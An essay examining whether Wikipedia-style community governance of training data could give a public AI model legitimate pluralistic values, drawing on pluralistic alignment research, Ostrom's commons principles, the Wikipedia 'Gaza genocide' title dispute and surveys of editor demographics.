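# Can community-governed training data give a public AI model legitimately pluralistic values?

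## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Community-governed training data is text, ratings or rules for training an AI model, where the contributors also decide what to include and how to settle disputes. Wikipedia is the best-known community that works this way. Its volunteers write the articles and also write, dispute and enforce the rules for them. Some people propose that a similar community should decide the values of a public model, meaning an AI model for general use that is accountable to a public and not only to a company. They hope that the community would have a right to decide and that the resulting values would be pluralistic, leaving room for several reasonable moral views.

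If a user asks a public model whether assisted dying is wrong, the model could answer yes or no, set out the main positions, or decline. Each option carries a moral judgement, even declining, which treats the question as one that a machine should leave alone. Someone has to choose, and with commercial models a company does. In the talk *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, Stefan Baack and Kasia Odrozek recount an interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about who decides the moral framework of its chatbot, ChatGPT. Altman said that the company meant to reflect the knowledge of all humanity, but when pressed he conceded, "Ultimately, the person who can overrule these decisions is me." Odrozek's alternative is data governed by rules that outsiders can see and contest, as they can with Wikipedia's.

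### Where values enter a model

A community that wanted to shape the answer on assisted dying could intervene at four points.

The earliest is pretraining, a long stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, explain why this stage may preserve a range of opinions. Training penalises the model when it gives a low probability to the words that follow. If p is the share of the text that gives a certain answer, and q is the probability that the model assigns to that answer, the average penalty is −Σ p log q, which is smallest when q equals p for every answer. A model trained on a hundred internet users' opinions about assisted dying should therefore reproduce roughly their mix of views. The match is only partial in practice, as *Reflections and New Directions for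 Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of other people.

Mid-training comes after most of pretraining. Developers continue the same kind of training on selected documents, which might include encyclopedia articles on end-of-life law or essays on how an assistant should handle moral disagreement. The selection is far smaller than the pretraining text, so a community could plausibly read and vet all of it.

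Demonstrations and ratings are used in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples, ratings or rules. People write sample answers, called demonstrations, and the model learns to imitate them. Other people compare several answers to the same question and record which they prefer. Developers usually use these records, known as preference data, to train a second model to predict the ratings. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

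The last entry point is a constitution, a written list of principles for the model to follow. One principle might be to describe the main positions on a contested moral question without ranking them. Developers can have a model rate draft answers against the list and use those ratings in place of human ones, or they can include the list in the instructions the model receives before each conversation.

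### What a pluralistic answer would be

Suppose that 60 percent of a country's people think assisted dying is acceptable for terminally ill adults who ask for it, 30 percent think it is always wrong, and 10 percent would allow it for any adult in unbearable suffering, terminally ill or not. A pluralistic model should respond to this disagreement rather than ignore it, and Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways it might do so.

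It might present the whole range of reasonable views, which they call Overton pluralism, after the political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers may add their own restrictions, for example for safety. The reasonable answers to a question x form the window W(x), and the model should give all of them instead of picking one. On assisted dying, it would present all three positions in one reply, whatever the 60/30/10 split, provided each is in the window.

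Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and then polling people on which groups are reasonable, with a minimum level of support. The smallest group's position appears in every reply if the minimum is five percent, but disappears if it is fifteen. Choosing the range of reasonable answers badly can also produce false balance, where a fringe claim is presented as equal to a well-supported one. Stating how much support each view has would help, though Sorensen and colleagues add that the models of the time did this poorly.

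Steerable pluralism is the ability to adopt a perspective on request and represent it faithfully. If a user asks for Catholic moral teaching on assisted dying, the model answers that it is always wrong and gives reasons a Catholic would recognise. Another user can ask for a utilitarian answer and get a different one. The answer doesn't depend on how many people hold the view. Somebody must still decide which perspectives the model may adopt, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels invite stereotypes. A changed answer is weak evidence of steerability, because a model can respond to a demographic label with a cliché. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore use fidelity to the requested view as the test.

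Distributional pluralism means that a model expresses each view as often as a population holds it. If users ask the model a thousand times for a one-line verdict on assisted dying, about 600 replies should follow the majority, 300 should call it always wrong, and 100 should take the most permissive position. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it suits a person seeking advice rather badly, because someone who asks once hears one view, chosen in effect at random. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that follows this rule will also repeat a harmful opinion as often as the population holds it.

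Ordinary fine-tuning on ratings can miss all three, even if the raters are a perfect sample of the country. If each rater prefers the answer that matches their own view, the majority's answer wins at least 60 percent of its comparisons, and a model trained only to win comparisons learns to give that answer every time. The usual measure of the gap between two distributions, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences. Between the model's answers and the country's views, it is half of 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4.

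Real models have shown a milder version of this narrowing. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers to international opinion surveys with people's answers, before and after the models were fine-tuned. They measured the distance between the two distributions of answers, which is zero when the distributions are identical. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. It also rose for every other model they tried on those surveys, though for GPT-3 only from 0.40 to 0.42. These are old models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results are weak evidence about how a current model would discuss assisted dying in conversation. They are still a reason not to assume that a wide range of contributors produces a wide range of answers.

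The question also requires choosing whose distribution of views the model should match. Wu and Bodhwani treat this choice as separate from the kind of pluralism, and use an invented example to show how much an overall match can hide. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other say yes. A model that reverses the two groups gets the overall result of 50 percent exactly right but is wrong about each group by 0.6. The danger is plainer in volunteer projects. If the volunteers split 85/5/10 on assisted dying in a country that splits 60/30/10, a model that matches the volunteers perfectly is off by 0.25 for the country, and under-represents only the people who think assisted dying is always wrong. Participation skew is a lasting difference of this sort between the people who contribute and the people affected by the result.

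Presenting the full range of reasonable views looks like the most natural aim for a public model that answers one citizen at a time. It is also the least researched aim. Of the 38 entries in Wu and Bodhwani's map of the literature, which runs to October 2026, 18 concern matching a distribution, 16 concern steering and four concern presenting the range. Those four evaluate the range only against the views of a population as a whole, never against a country's or a subgroup's views as such. This aim also leaves the most to human judgement, because someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

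### How volunteers make and govern a shared good

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler coined the term "commons-based peer production" for work like Wikipedia's. He explains it in *Peer Production and Sharing*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). The work is commons-based because nobody has an owner's exclusive control over the materials or the product. It is peer production because contributors choose their own tasks instead of taking orders from a manager, as employees do, or following prices, as traders do. Free software, which thousands of programmers write and anyone may copy and change, was the leading example.

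Such projects succeed only if the work is modular, meaning that people can make the pieces independently before anyone assembles them. Most of the pieces must also be small, or fine-grained, because the size of the smallest useful contribution limits how many people can take part. Benkler's *The Economics of Social Production* compares the five minutes it takes to moderate a comment on the technology site Slashdot with the hours it takes to write a software fix. Wikibooks, Wikipedia's sister project for writing textbooks, shows what happens when the pieces are too large. By mid-2005 very few of its books were usable even as partial textbooks, and one person had written most of each of those few. Benkler's explanation, which draws on a similar project in South Africa, is that a school textbook has to follow official guidelines and be coherent throughout, so each contributor must take on a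 large piece, and many give up.

Combining the pieces must also take little effort. Benkler, in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm*, points out that somebody has to check the contributions and fit them together. If whoever does this ends up owning the result, the volunteers lose much of their reason to work for free. The remedy is to keep the effort low, through a respected hierarchy as in Linux, review by other contributors, or averaging many overlapping contributions.

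The four entry points for values meet these conditions to different degrees. Preference data suits volunteers well, because comparing two answers about assisted dying takes about a minute and doesn't depend on anyone else's work. The principles in a constitution have to be consistent with one another, so a constitution, like a textbook, is harder to divide among volunteers. All four have trouble with the condition that contributions be easy to combine. A Wikipedia editor can merge a paragraph into an article with almost no effort, but merging ten thousand ratings into a model takes a training run on hardware that few volunteers own. A community that fully governs its data may therefore still depend on someone else to train a model on it.

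Benkler also warns that a contributor can damage a joint project by bending it too far towards his or her own values, which alienates the others. He counts this as a way of appropriating the common product, alongside selling it for private gain. It is misconduct in an encyclopedia, but when a project's whole product is a set of values, it is harder to tell contributing from appropriating.

So volunteers need rules, and ways of making them stick. The standard account of how communities manage this comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied farmers, herders and fishers with a resource in common. The systems in her main comparison had lasted between 100 and more than 1,000 years. Their particular rules had little in common, so Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, looked for more general features and arrived at eight design principles:

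1. Clear boundaries, both of the resource and of the group entitled to use it. Each September the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, draw up a list of everyone eligible to fish, and they name every usable fishing site.
2. Rules that fit local conditions and keep benefits in proportion to costs. In a federation of nine Philippine irrigation societies, the three that supply 48 percent of the labour and materials receive 55 percent of the water.
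3. A say in changing the rules for most of the people whom the rules affect. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two canals in Valencia, in Spain, met at a monastery to draw up and approve their own regulations.
4. Monitoring by the users themselves or by people accountable to them. A Valencian farmer waiting for the water keeps an eye on the farmers whose turns come first.
5. Graduated sanctions, which start low and rise with the seriousness of the offence. In fifteenth-century Castellón the guards could impose heavy fines for taking water, but they usually took a few pennies at most.
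6. Quick and cheap ways to resolve conflicts. Valencia's water court meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral, hears farmers without lawyers and decides at once.
7. Recognition by outside authorities of the right to organise. Local officials in Alanya accept the fishers' signed agreement every year.
8. Nested layers of organisation, where the resource is part of a larger system. Each of the nine Philippine societies runs its own affairs, and their heads decide together when to rebuild the dam that they share.

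The principles support one another. People will follow a burdensome rule if they can see that most others follow it too, and users can see this when they write the rules and monitor compliance themselves. In Castellón, Ostrom estimates, about 1,000 irrigators had some 25,000 chances a year to take water illegally, but the books of fines record only about 200 thefts. Even if the guards missed three thefts in four, the irrigators stole water at only about 3% of those chances.

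Ostrom called the list speculative in 1990 and did not claim that every principle was necessary. Her chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) reports a later review of 33 studies by Michael Cox, in which 24 supported the principles moderately or strongly and only one strongly opposed them. But the principles explain why an institution lasts, and an institution can last without being fair to everyone under it. In Alicante, another of Ostrom's Spanish cases, a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the irrigators' general assembly, but 63 percent of the farms were smaller than one hectare.

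Unlike water, data can be copied without leaving less for anyone else. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, still applies all eight principles to AI, arguing that the labour of curating, documenting and hosting a dataset is scarce even if the dataset is not. In Garrido-Merchán's view, the principle that most sharply separates a commons from a firm or a regulator is the say in changing the rules, since a firm's owners set its rules and a regulator sets them by statute. It is a further question whether principles for managing a canal also suit a choice of values, which affects many people who never contributed.

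### The right to decide, and whether the decision takes effect

Legitimacy is the right of a process to decide for others. Political scientists who study the European Union have examined it closely because the Union makes binding rules for people who often feel remote from it. Fritz Scharpf divided legitimacy into input, or government by the people, and output, or government for the people. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput, which is whether the process between input and output is open, accountable, competent and free of corruption.

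All three apply to the answer on assisted dying. Input concerns who took part. If a few hundred English-speaking programmers chose the answer, doctors, disabled people, religious believers and the dying could fairly object that nobody had asked them. Process concerns how the decision was made: whether the rules were public, whether the losing side could appeal, and whether a small organised group had taken over the community's rules and offices (governance capture). Output concerns the answer people get. An answer that misstates the law or treats a user in despair carelessly is bad, however many people voted for it.

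Schmidt argues that good results can make up for thin participation, and that wide participation can lead people to accept disappointing results. Good procedure cannot make up for weakness in either, but bad procedure can discredit both. If Schmidt is right, excellent rules are not enough to make a volunteer community with a narrow membership legitimate. It would also have to widen its membership or show that its decisions serve the people outside it.

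Assessing a case of community governance therefore means asking whether the process was entitled to decide and whether its outcome reached the model. The evidence for the process's entitlement is in its membership, rules, appeals and results. The best way to tell whether the outcome reached the model is to compare a model trained with the community's contribution to an otherwise identical one trained without it, on questions like the one about assisted dying.

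Answering yes to one question doesn't settle the other. A broad and careful assembly might write a constitution that no developer uses in training, or contribute a few thousand ratings that have almost no effect among millions of others. Conversely, a company's private guidelines for its paid raters might change what a model tells millions of users about assisted dying, though none of those users helped write them.

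## How English Wikipedia settles what a disputed article says

For 25 years, the volunteers of the English-language Wikipedia have decided what a single shared text should say about abortion, religion and war, without a chief editor who can overrule them. They rely on a few policies about what an article may contain and a series of procedures for resolving disagreements about how to apply them. A community deciding what a public model should say about assisted dying would probably start by copying both.

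### The policies on content

The neutral point of view policy tells editors to survey the reliable sources on a subject and report the views in them proportionately, without endorsing any. Neutrality "means including all verifiable points of view which have sufficient due weight", according to the policy text reproduced in a draft article in The Signpost, the volunteers' newspaper. Weight depends on a view's standing in reliable sources, not on how many people hold it. In the country that splits 60/30/10 on assisted dying, the ten percent would open it to any adult in unbearable suffering. Their view might get half of an article's section on ethics if many philosophers defend it, and a single sentence if hardly any do.

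Verifiability means readers can check every claim against something already published. An editor who is certain of a fact must still find a source for it, and anyone may delete a disputed claim that has no citation. The policy against original research bars editors from adding their own findings or combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. A doctor who has cared for dying patients for thirty years can't add what she has learned to the article on assisted dying unless somebody has published it.

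These policies let people who will never agree on a moral question argue about one that is easier to settle. Editors can argue about what the best sources call a war rather than whether it is a genocide. Much of the conflict then moves to the choice of sources, which editors also decide. In June 2024, for instance, they judged the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

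### From an edit to the Arbitration Committee

Most disputes start with an edit and are settled by further edits. Anyone can change most articles, and anyone who dislikes a change can undo it, which editors call reverting. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page, so a revert takes seconds. To limit repeated reverting, the rules allow an editor three reverts on a page in 24 hours, and only one on a page about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

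Editors who still disagree go to the talk page, a discussion page attached to each article. They are supposed to reach consensus there, meaning an outcome that answers the objections based on policy. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, and it isn't decided by majority vote. If they can't agree, one of them can put a specific question to editors across the site by opening a request for comment, which usually runs for about a month. Proposals to rename an article go through a similar procedure called a requested move. Participants name the option they prefer and give reasons. They call these contributions "!votes", using the programmers' symbol for "not", because numbers alone aren't supposed to decide the outcome.

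An experienced editor who took no part in the discussion then closes it. The closer reads all of it, gives less weight to arguments that ignore policy, and writes a reasoned verdict. Anyone who thinks the closer misjudged the discussion can ask other editors to review the verdict.

Administrators, volunteers to whom the community has given extra technical powers, deal mainly with behaviour. They can lock a page, block an account or ban someone from a subject. Penalties often start small. Wikipedia's Arbitration Enforcement page, where editors report misconduct in the most heated subjects, records that in October 2023 an administrator barred one editor from the article on the Israel–Hamas war and its talk page for 48 hours, for offences that included edit warring and misleading descriptions of edits. The Signpost counted six thousand discussions in 2025 on the noticeboards where editors bring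 such problems.

The Arbitration Committee, which editors elect, hears conduct cases that nobody else could resolve, but it doesn't rule on what an article should say. After two resignations, nine of its 15 seats were open in the December 2025 election (The Signpost, 2025). In January 2025 the committee banned eight editors, six pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israeli, from the topic of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict for their conduct, not their views. Nobody has permanent authority to decide an article's content, and a decision on a disputed sentence stands until a later discussion replaces it.

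### The dispute over "Gaza genocide"

On 29 December 2023, less than three months into the war in Gaza, an editor created an article called "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". Six days later, under the rules for that conflict, an administrator restricted editing to accounts that were at least 30 days old and had made at least 500 edits.

On 3 May 2024 editors opened a requested move with three candidate titles: "Gaza genocide question", "Gaza genocide accusation" and "Gaza genocide". Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Gaza Genocide”* (2024) describes the arguments. Supporters of "Gaza genocide" compiled a survey of what scholars and experts had said, and argued that it was the most common term in reliable sources. Opponents replied that reliable sources also documented serious disagreement, so the title would break the policy against judgemental titles.

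Both sides accepted that scholarly opinion mattered, but it was hard to determine. Supporters cited a Holocaust historian who saw a consensus among genocide scholars. They also cited a poll in which only a third of Middle East scholars called Israel's actions genocide, and another 41 percent called them major war crimes akin to genocide. The neutrality policy has no formula for choosing between the two groups of experts.

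Joe Roe, an archaeologist at the University of Bern, closed the discussion. He counted roughly 23 editors for "question", 26 for "accusation" and 32 for "Gaza genocide". Some had backed more than one title, and after allowing for this he put the division at about 31 to 27 in favour of "Gaza genocide", a majority of 53 percent. When another editor objected that this majority was too thin, Roe stood by his assessment. He gave less weight to the other side because a significant minority of its comments made no argument from policy and simply denied that a genocide was happening. He judged the case from sources "contested but not convincingly rebutted" and found a rough consensus for "Gaza genocide".

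Several editors told Jewish Journal that this was in effect a head count. One who had left Wikipedia after thousands of edits said that "whoever has the numbers decides what the scholarly consensus is", because the side with more people searching will find more sources. An editor with experience moderating the subject thought the verdict was reasonable given the numbers and arguments, but doubted that the new title had improved the article. Another editor challenged the closure on 22 July, but the title stayed.

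One argument for the title was that titles assert nothing. For example, Wikipedia's title "Extraterrestrial life" does not affirm that aliens exist. This argument fitted the article of July 2024, which began by reporting that various bodies had accused Israel of genocide. By November 2025, however, the article itself asserted that there was a genocide, and its first sentence described the Gaza genocide as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" by Israel.

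Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales objected to this publicly. On 2 November 2025, he wrote on the article's talk page that it stated a highly contested claim as fact and needed immediate correction. In a CNN interview that aired the next day, he called it "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a long time". He suggested an opening that said governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected" the characterisation of Israel's actions as genocide (Wilmot, 2026, *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*). *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame* (Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones, 2025) corrects press reports that Wales had locked the page. An administrator had already locked it on 28 October, and Wales no longer had the power to do so.

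Editors answered Wales as they would have answered anyone. "Show your homework and argue your position," one wrote, adding that Wales was "just an editor". Another asked why the article should give the views of UN bodies and human rights scholars the same weight as those of partisan commentators and governments. "Because that's what neutrality demands," Wales replied, according to the draft in The Signpost, which he warned might misrepresent his views. He thought editors should document a debate that included major governments. His critics thought genocide was a question for experts, and that presenting governments' views alongside theirs would create false balance.

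The policy can support either reading, because reliable sources report both the experts' findings and the governments' denials. The evidence had also changed since the vote on the title. In December 2025, the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR, 2025) wrote a letter opposing Wales and Sanger. It quoted a resolution from that August in which the International Association of Genocide Scholars found that Israel's conduct met the legal definition of genocide. A rule that articles follow sources lets an article change when expert opinion does, which is a point in the rule's favour whatever one thinks of the disputed sentence.

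In late 2026 the article still opens with the wording that Wales attacked. Four other requests to rename it and two attempts to have it deleted quickly have failed. The governance is impressive because the rules were public, the closer gave reasons, people could challenge the verdict, and the founder had no veto. Wales could only post an argument, which he lost, whereas Sam Altman has said that he can overrule decisions about ChatGPT's moral framework. The participation is less impressive, since about 58 editors chose a title for an encyclopedia with nearly 300,000 volunteers and far more readers.

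### The procedures and Ostrom's principles

Ostrom's principles for lasting commons fit many of these procedures. The selection of featured articles, those that editors consider the best on the site, is a less contentious example than Gaza. An editor nominates an article, and reviewers check it against written criteria and list its faults. The nominator fixes them or argues back, and the article is featured only if the reviewers agree that it meets the criteria. Editors wrote the criteria to suit an encyclopedia and can change them. They also monitor articles themselves and settle objections on a public page with little effort. An article that deteriorates can lose its status in a later review.

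Sanctions are graduated, from a warning to a short block to a permanent ban. The organisation is also nested, since each language edition makes its own rules and chooses its own administrators.

Wikipedia fits less well on boundaries. An irrigator in Valencia knew who else was entitled to the water, but Wikipedia's editors mostly use pseudonyms, and one person can run several accounts, called sock puppets, to fake support. In its 2025 case on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, the Arbitration Committee found that sock puppets were causing significant disruption. The threshold of 30 days and 500 edits limits who can edit the most contested articles, but it also excludes newcomers who know the subject well.

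Ostrom's principle that people affected by rules should have a say in changing them is harder to apply to Wikipedia. Farmers who shared a canal made the rules and lived with the results. Any Wikipedia editor can join a policy debate, but most people an article affects only read it or appear in it. A public model would have the same problem on a larger scale.

Recognition by outside authorities is the condition that has weakened most since 2025. In January of that year it emerged that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, planned to identify editors whose contributions it considered antisemitic. In April the interim US attorney in Washington accused the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, of letting foreign actors spread propaganda, and questioned its tax exemption. In August James Comer and Nancy Mace, Republicans who chair House panels, demanded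 records for an inquiry into bias. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) objected that Congress has no constitutional authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions.

*Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that some governments have gone much further and sent volunteers to penal colonies. The Foundation has responded by raising its lobbying budget and enlarging its human rights team. In January 2026 Bernadette Meehan, a former US ambassador, became its chief executive. In Britain, Wikipedia has "for now" avoided "Category 1", the most demanding designation under the Online Safety Act, according to The Signpost (2026).

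Disputes over Wikipedia articles matter more now because chatbots get a large share of their information from the site, as Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) points out. A group that changes an article may also change what a chatbot tells people, and advocates on both sides of the Gaza dispute accuse each other of trying to do this. Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) describes twenty years of attacks on the encyclopedia and relates them to what AI learns. ADL's *Damage Done* complains that the contributions of banned editors remain in place without review. The ADL has its own quarrel with Wikipedia, but its complaint identifies a real gap, because the arbitrators punish conduct and a banned editor's work stays unless other volunteers go back over it.

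In June 2026 editors banned Sanger indefinitely while he was promoting an initiative to protect "currently disfavoured views and groups" from bias. They accused him of canvassing, or recruiting sympathisers to sway a discussion. Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, reports that Sanger denies this and calls the site a "mob-rule anarchy". Britta Gustafson, an editor since Wikipedia's first year, replied on Techdirt that his offence was appealing to his followers for help in changing the rules, not the initiative itself. A ban on canvassing protects a community from a takeover by an organised group, but it also hinders people who think their views are missing, because the obvious remedy is to bring in more people who share them.

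The Foundation doesn't write articles, and its official comment on the Gaza dispute described Wales as one of hundreds of thousands of editors. But in 2025 it convened a working group to explore common neutrality standards for its projects, and Wales says he has been leading the group. A binding standard might help a small language edition whose administrators had departed from neutrality. It would also take away some of the volunteers' power to set their own rules, and that power makes Wikipedia a commons in Ostrom's sense.

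### Rules that a small early group wrote

Volunteers may have the right to change the rules and still seldom change the important ones. For *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016) followed links from the page "Assume good faith" to collect every page they could find that set out or discussed how editors should behave. They found 1,976 pages as of August 2015. Only 56 were policies and 113 were guidelines. Most of the rest were essays, which offer editors' non-binding advice.

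The neutrality policy ranked first among the pages by centrality, which is the chance that a reader who keeps following links at random, with an occasional jump elsewhere, will be on a given page. It dates from December 2001, when Wikipedia was less than a year old. Verifiability, from August 2003, ranked second, and the ban on original research, from December 2003, ranked ninth. Eleven of the top twenty pages existed before 2004, when the number of active editors was below 3 percent of its March 2007 peak. The ranking changed little between 2001 and 2015, with a correlation of 0.87 between a page's centrality in those two years.

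Heaberlin and DeDeo's charitable explanation is that the early rules may have been good ones, or may have attracted newcomers who already agreed with them. Their less charitable explanation is that the first editors may have written rules that suited themselves. If many of them were students with flexible hours, they might have favoured procedures that reward people who can answer criticism within minutes, and a later volunteer with a day job would lose arguments despite putting in just as much time. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. It also measures how prominent pages are, not how stable their wording is, so a policy could have kept its rank while editors rewrote much of it. Many other old pages never became important.

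The finding is still a warning for a community that governs a model's values, because the people who join in the first year may settle what fairness or harm means for a much larger group that arrives later. Those early members are likely to be enthusiasts for the technology. Wikipedia's core policies have no expiry date, but the founders of such a project could make every rule lapse on a set date unless the members at that time renew it.

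### Neutrality as a rule for an assistant

An encyclopedia only has to describe a dispute, but a public AI model also has to respond to a person's situation. Suppose a woman tells the model that her father has motor neurone disease and has asked her to help him die, and she asks what to do. The model could describe the main moral positions in proportion to their standing in reliable sources, but she has probably heard them already. It also has to decide whether to offer advice, whether to explain how clinics abroad work, and whether to treat her message as a sign of a crisis. If it can act on her behalf, it must also decide whether to book the journey.

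Wikipedia's policies give little help with any of this. Published sources can establish what the law is and what doctors recommend in general, but not what this model should do for this woman. Her account of her father is unverifiable by Wikipedia's standard because nobody has published it. Advising her means applying general knowledge to her case and drawing a conclusion that no source has drawn, which the ban on original research forbids.

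The procedures don't carry over easily to a model either. Editors spent more than two months on the title of one article. A model answers huge numbers of questions, each a little different, and no editor can weigh the arguments and judge the outcome for every one. The community would have to write general rules and rely on training to make the model apply them well.

Defenders of the Wikipedia approach can reasonably reply that describing disagreement fairly is itself a rule a model can follow. A constitution could require the model to set out the main positions without endorsing one, which is the aim of Overton pluralism. The model could choose which views to include by their standing in reliable sources, as Wikipedia does, whereas Sorensen and colleagues would poll the public. Raters who disagree about assisted dying could still agree on whether an answer described both sides fairly. A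 model that followed the rule would also be less likely to push millions of users towards one opinion. It could still help the daughter by explaining what a palliative doctor, a priest and a lawyer would each want her to consider.

This reply seems right for a large class of questions, including the bare question of whether assisted dying is wrong. But the Gaza dispute shows how much judgement the rule still leaves to whoever applies it. Wales and his opponents all accepted neutrality but disagreed completely about whether the article was neutral. Someone would have to make the same choice for a model, between experts and governments or between philosophers and the public.

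Wikipedia's editors have also made rules that go beyond neutrality. Their policy on biographies of living people, which dates from December 2005 and ranked fifth in the norm network, tells them to remove poorly sourced contentious claims about a living person at once, without waiting for discussion. Editors based that rule on their judgment that the risk of harming someone outweighed the value of keeping a claim that might be true, not on a survey of sources. So volunteers can agree on what to do as well as on what to describe, at least in the narrow task of publishing an encyclopedia.

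An assistant would need many more rules of this kind, about when to refuse, warn or act. Contributors could not settle disagreements about these rules by counting the reliable sources on each side, so the rules would depend more on who the contributors were.

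## Who edits Wikipedia and how that shows in the articles

Wikipedia's editors are mostly men, and a small fraction of them make most of the edits. Researchers have looked for effects on which subjects get an article, which political side the wording favours, and how editions in different languages describe the same event. The effects differ a good deal, and one coverage gap has reversed although the mix of editors has hardly changed.

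### What surveys of editors can establish

The newest published figures on gender come from the Wikimedia Foundation's survey of active editors, conducted in March and April 2024 according to the Foundation's page *Community Insights*. *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (Wiki Education, 2025) reports that 80 percent of respondents identified as men, 14 percent as women and 5 percent as gender diverse, while 4 percent preferred not to say. Respondents could choose more than one category. Among US editors, the share of women has stayed between 16 and 18 percent in recent years. Black Americans make up 14.2 percent of the US population but 3 percent of US editors, and Hispanic Americans make up 19.5 percent of the population but 3.2 percent of editors.

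These percentages describe the editors who answered, who may differ from those who didn't. The Foundation emailed a sample of editors, who had to opt in before they received the questionnaire. *Community Insights 2025 Test* explains that the Foundation considered recruiting editors on the site instead, but the tool failed to log about a fifth of their responses, mainly from people using Firefox or ad blockers. The Foundation therefore kept using email and dropped the opt-in step. According to *Community Insights 2026*, the latest invitations went out on 16 April 2026, and response rates looked much the same as before.

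Figures on where editors live are far older. Wikipedia's demographics page, *Wikipedians/Demographics*, relies on a 2011 survey in which 20 percent lived in the United States, 12 percent in Germany and 7 percent in Russia. India, with 3 percent, was the only country in the top ten outside Europe and North America. The best-known source on age and education is a 2008 survey, in which the average contributor was in their mid-twenties and 62 percent had a high school or undergraduate qualification as their highest. An editor who was 25 then is over 40 now, so those answers are a poor guide to today's community.

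Editors' politics are even harder to establish. In a 2023 survey of Wikipedia users, which included both readers and editors, respondents placed themselves on a scale from left to right. Bayer (2024), in *New survey of over 100,000 Wikipedia users*, plotted the unweighted answers and found more people left of centre than right, and a substantial group at the far-right end. But of the 100,332 people who started the 200-question survey, 10,576 finished, and those who did are unlikely to be typical users.

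The concentration of work is easier to measure, because Wikipedia logs every edit. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) counts more than 600,000 accounts across all languages with at least one edit in the previous 30 days, 45 percent of them on the English edition. More than 15 million registered users have edited the English edition, so only about 2 percent of them are active in a given month. The work is very unequal even among editors. *Structural Differentiation in Social Media* (Matei and Britt, 2017) attributes 77 percent of the content of Wikipedia's first decade to the top 1 percent of editors. *Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) found that a small group also dominated articles on science, cooking, conspiracy theories and controversies in more than 150 language editions between 2001 and 2024. That study excluded bots, which make nearly 40 percent of edits, often for chores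 such as fixing links. Administrator posts can be as concentrated as editing. On German Wikipedia, 142 of 168 administrator appointments went to people who had joined by 2010, according to *Wikipedia Community Health Dashboards* (Denina, Aliprandi and colleagues, 2026).

### Correcting the gender estimate

The most quoted figure on Wikipedia's gender gap, that fewer than 13 percent of contributors are women, also comes from the 2008 survey. The Foundation and the United Nations University put a notice on every Wikipedia page, and 179,192 people responded, about 0.4 percent of visitors while the notice was up. The notice reached readers as well as editors, so Hill and Shaw (2013), in *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited*, could check the result against a representative phone survey of American adults that the Pew Research Center conducted less than two months later. Women made up 39.9 percent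 of the American readers who responded to the notice but 49 percent of the Wikipedia readers in Pew's sample, so they were evidently less willing than men to respond.

Hill and Shaw merged the two groups of American readers and estimated the probability p, called a propensity score, that a reader of a given age, sex, education and family situation would answer the notice. They then gave every editor in the survey a weight of 1/p. If one in 200 people of one kind answers and one in 400 of another, each answer from the second kind represents twice as many people.

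The size of the correction for women follows from one number in their model. It is a logistic regression, which works with odds, and its coefficient for women was −0.31. A woman's odds of answering were therefore e^−0.31, or about 0.73, times those of a man who was alike in every other measured respect. Since very few people of either sex answered, each woman's answer should count about 1/0.73, or 1.36, times as much as a similar man's. Women gave 17.8 percent of American editors' answers, so this adjustment alone gives

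(17.8 × 1.36) / (17.8 × 1.36 + 82.2) ≈ 0.23.

The full model, which adjusts for the other traits as well, gives 22.7 percent. It changed other estimates too:

| Share of editors, in percent | US, raw | US, corrected | All countries, raw | All countries, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 17.8 | 22.7 | 12.7 | 16.1 |
| Married | 30.9 | 36.3 | 33.2 | 38.4 |
| With children | 16.4 | 27.6 | 14.4 | 25.3 |
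| Immigrants | 12.1 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Students | 46.0 | 38.5 | 47.7 | 40.3 |

The gender gap narrowed but remained, and the share of parents changed the most. Women's share of American editors, at 22.7 percent, was already close to the Foundation's worldwide goal of 25 percent, and Hill and Shaw suggested that the Foundation might want to aim higher.

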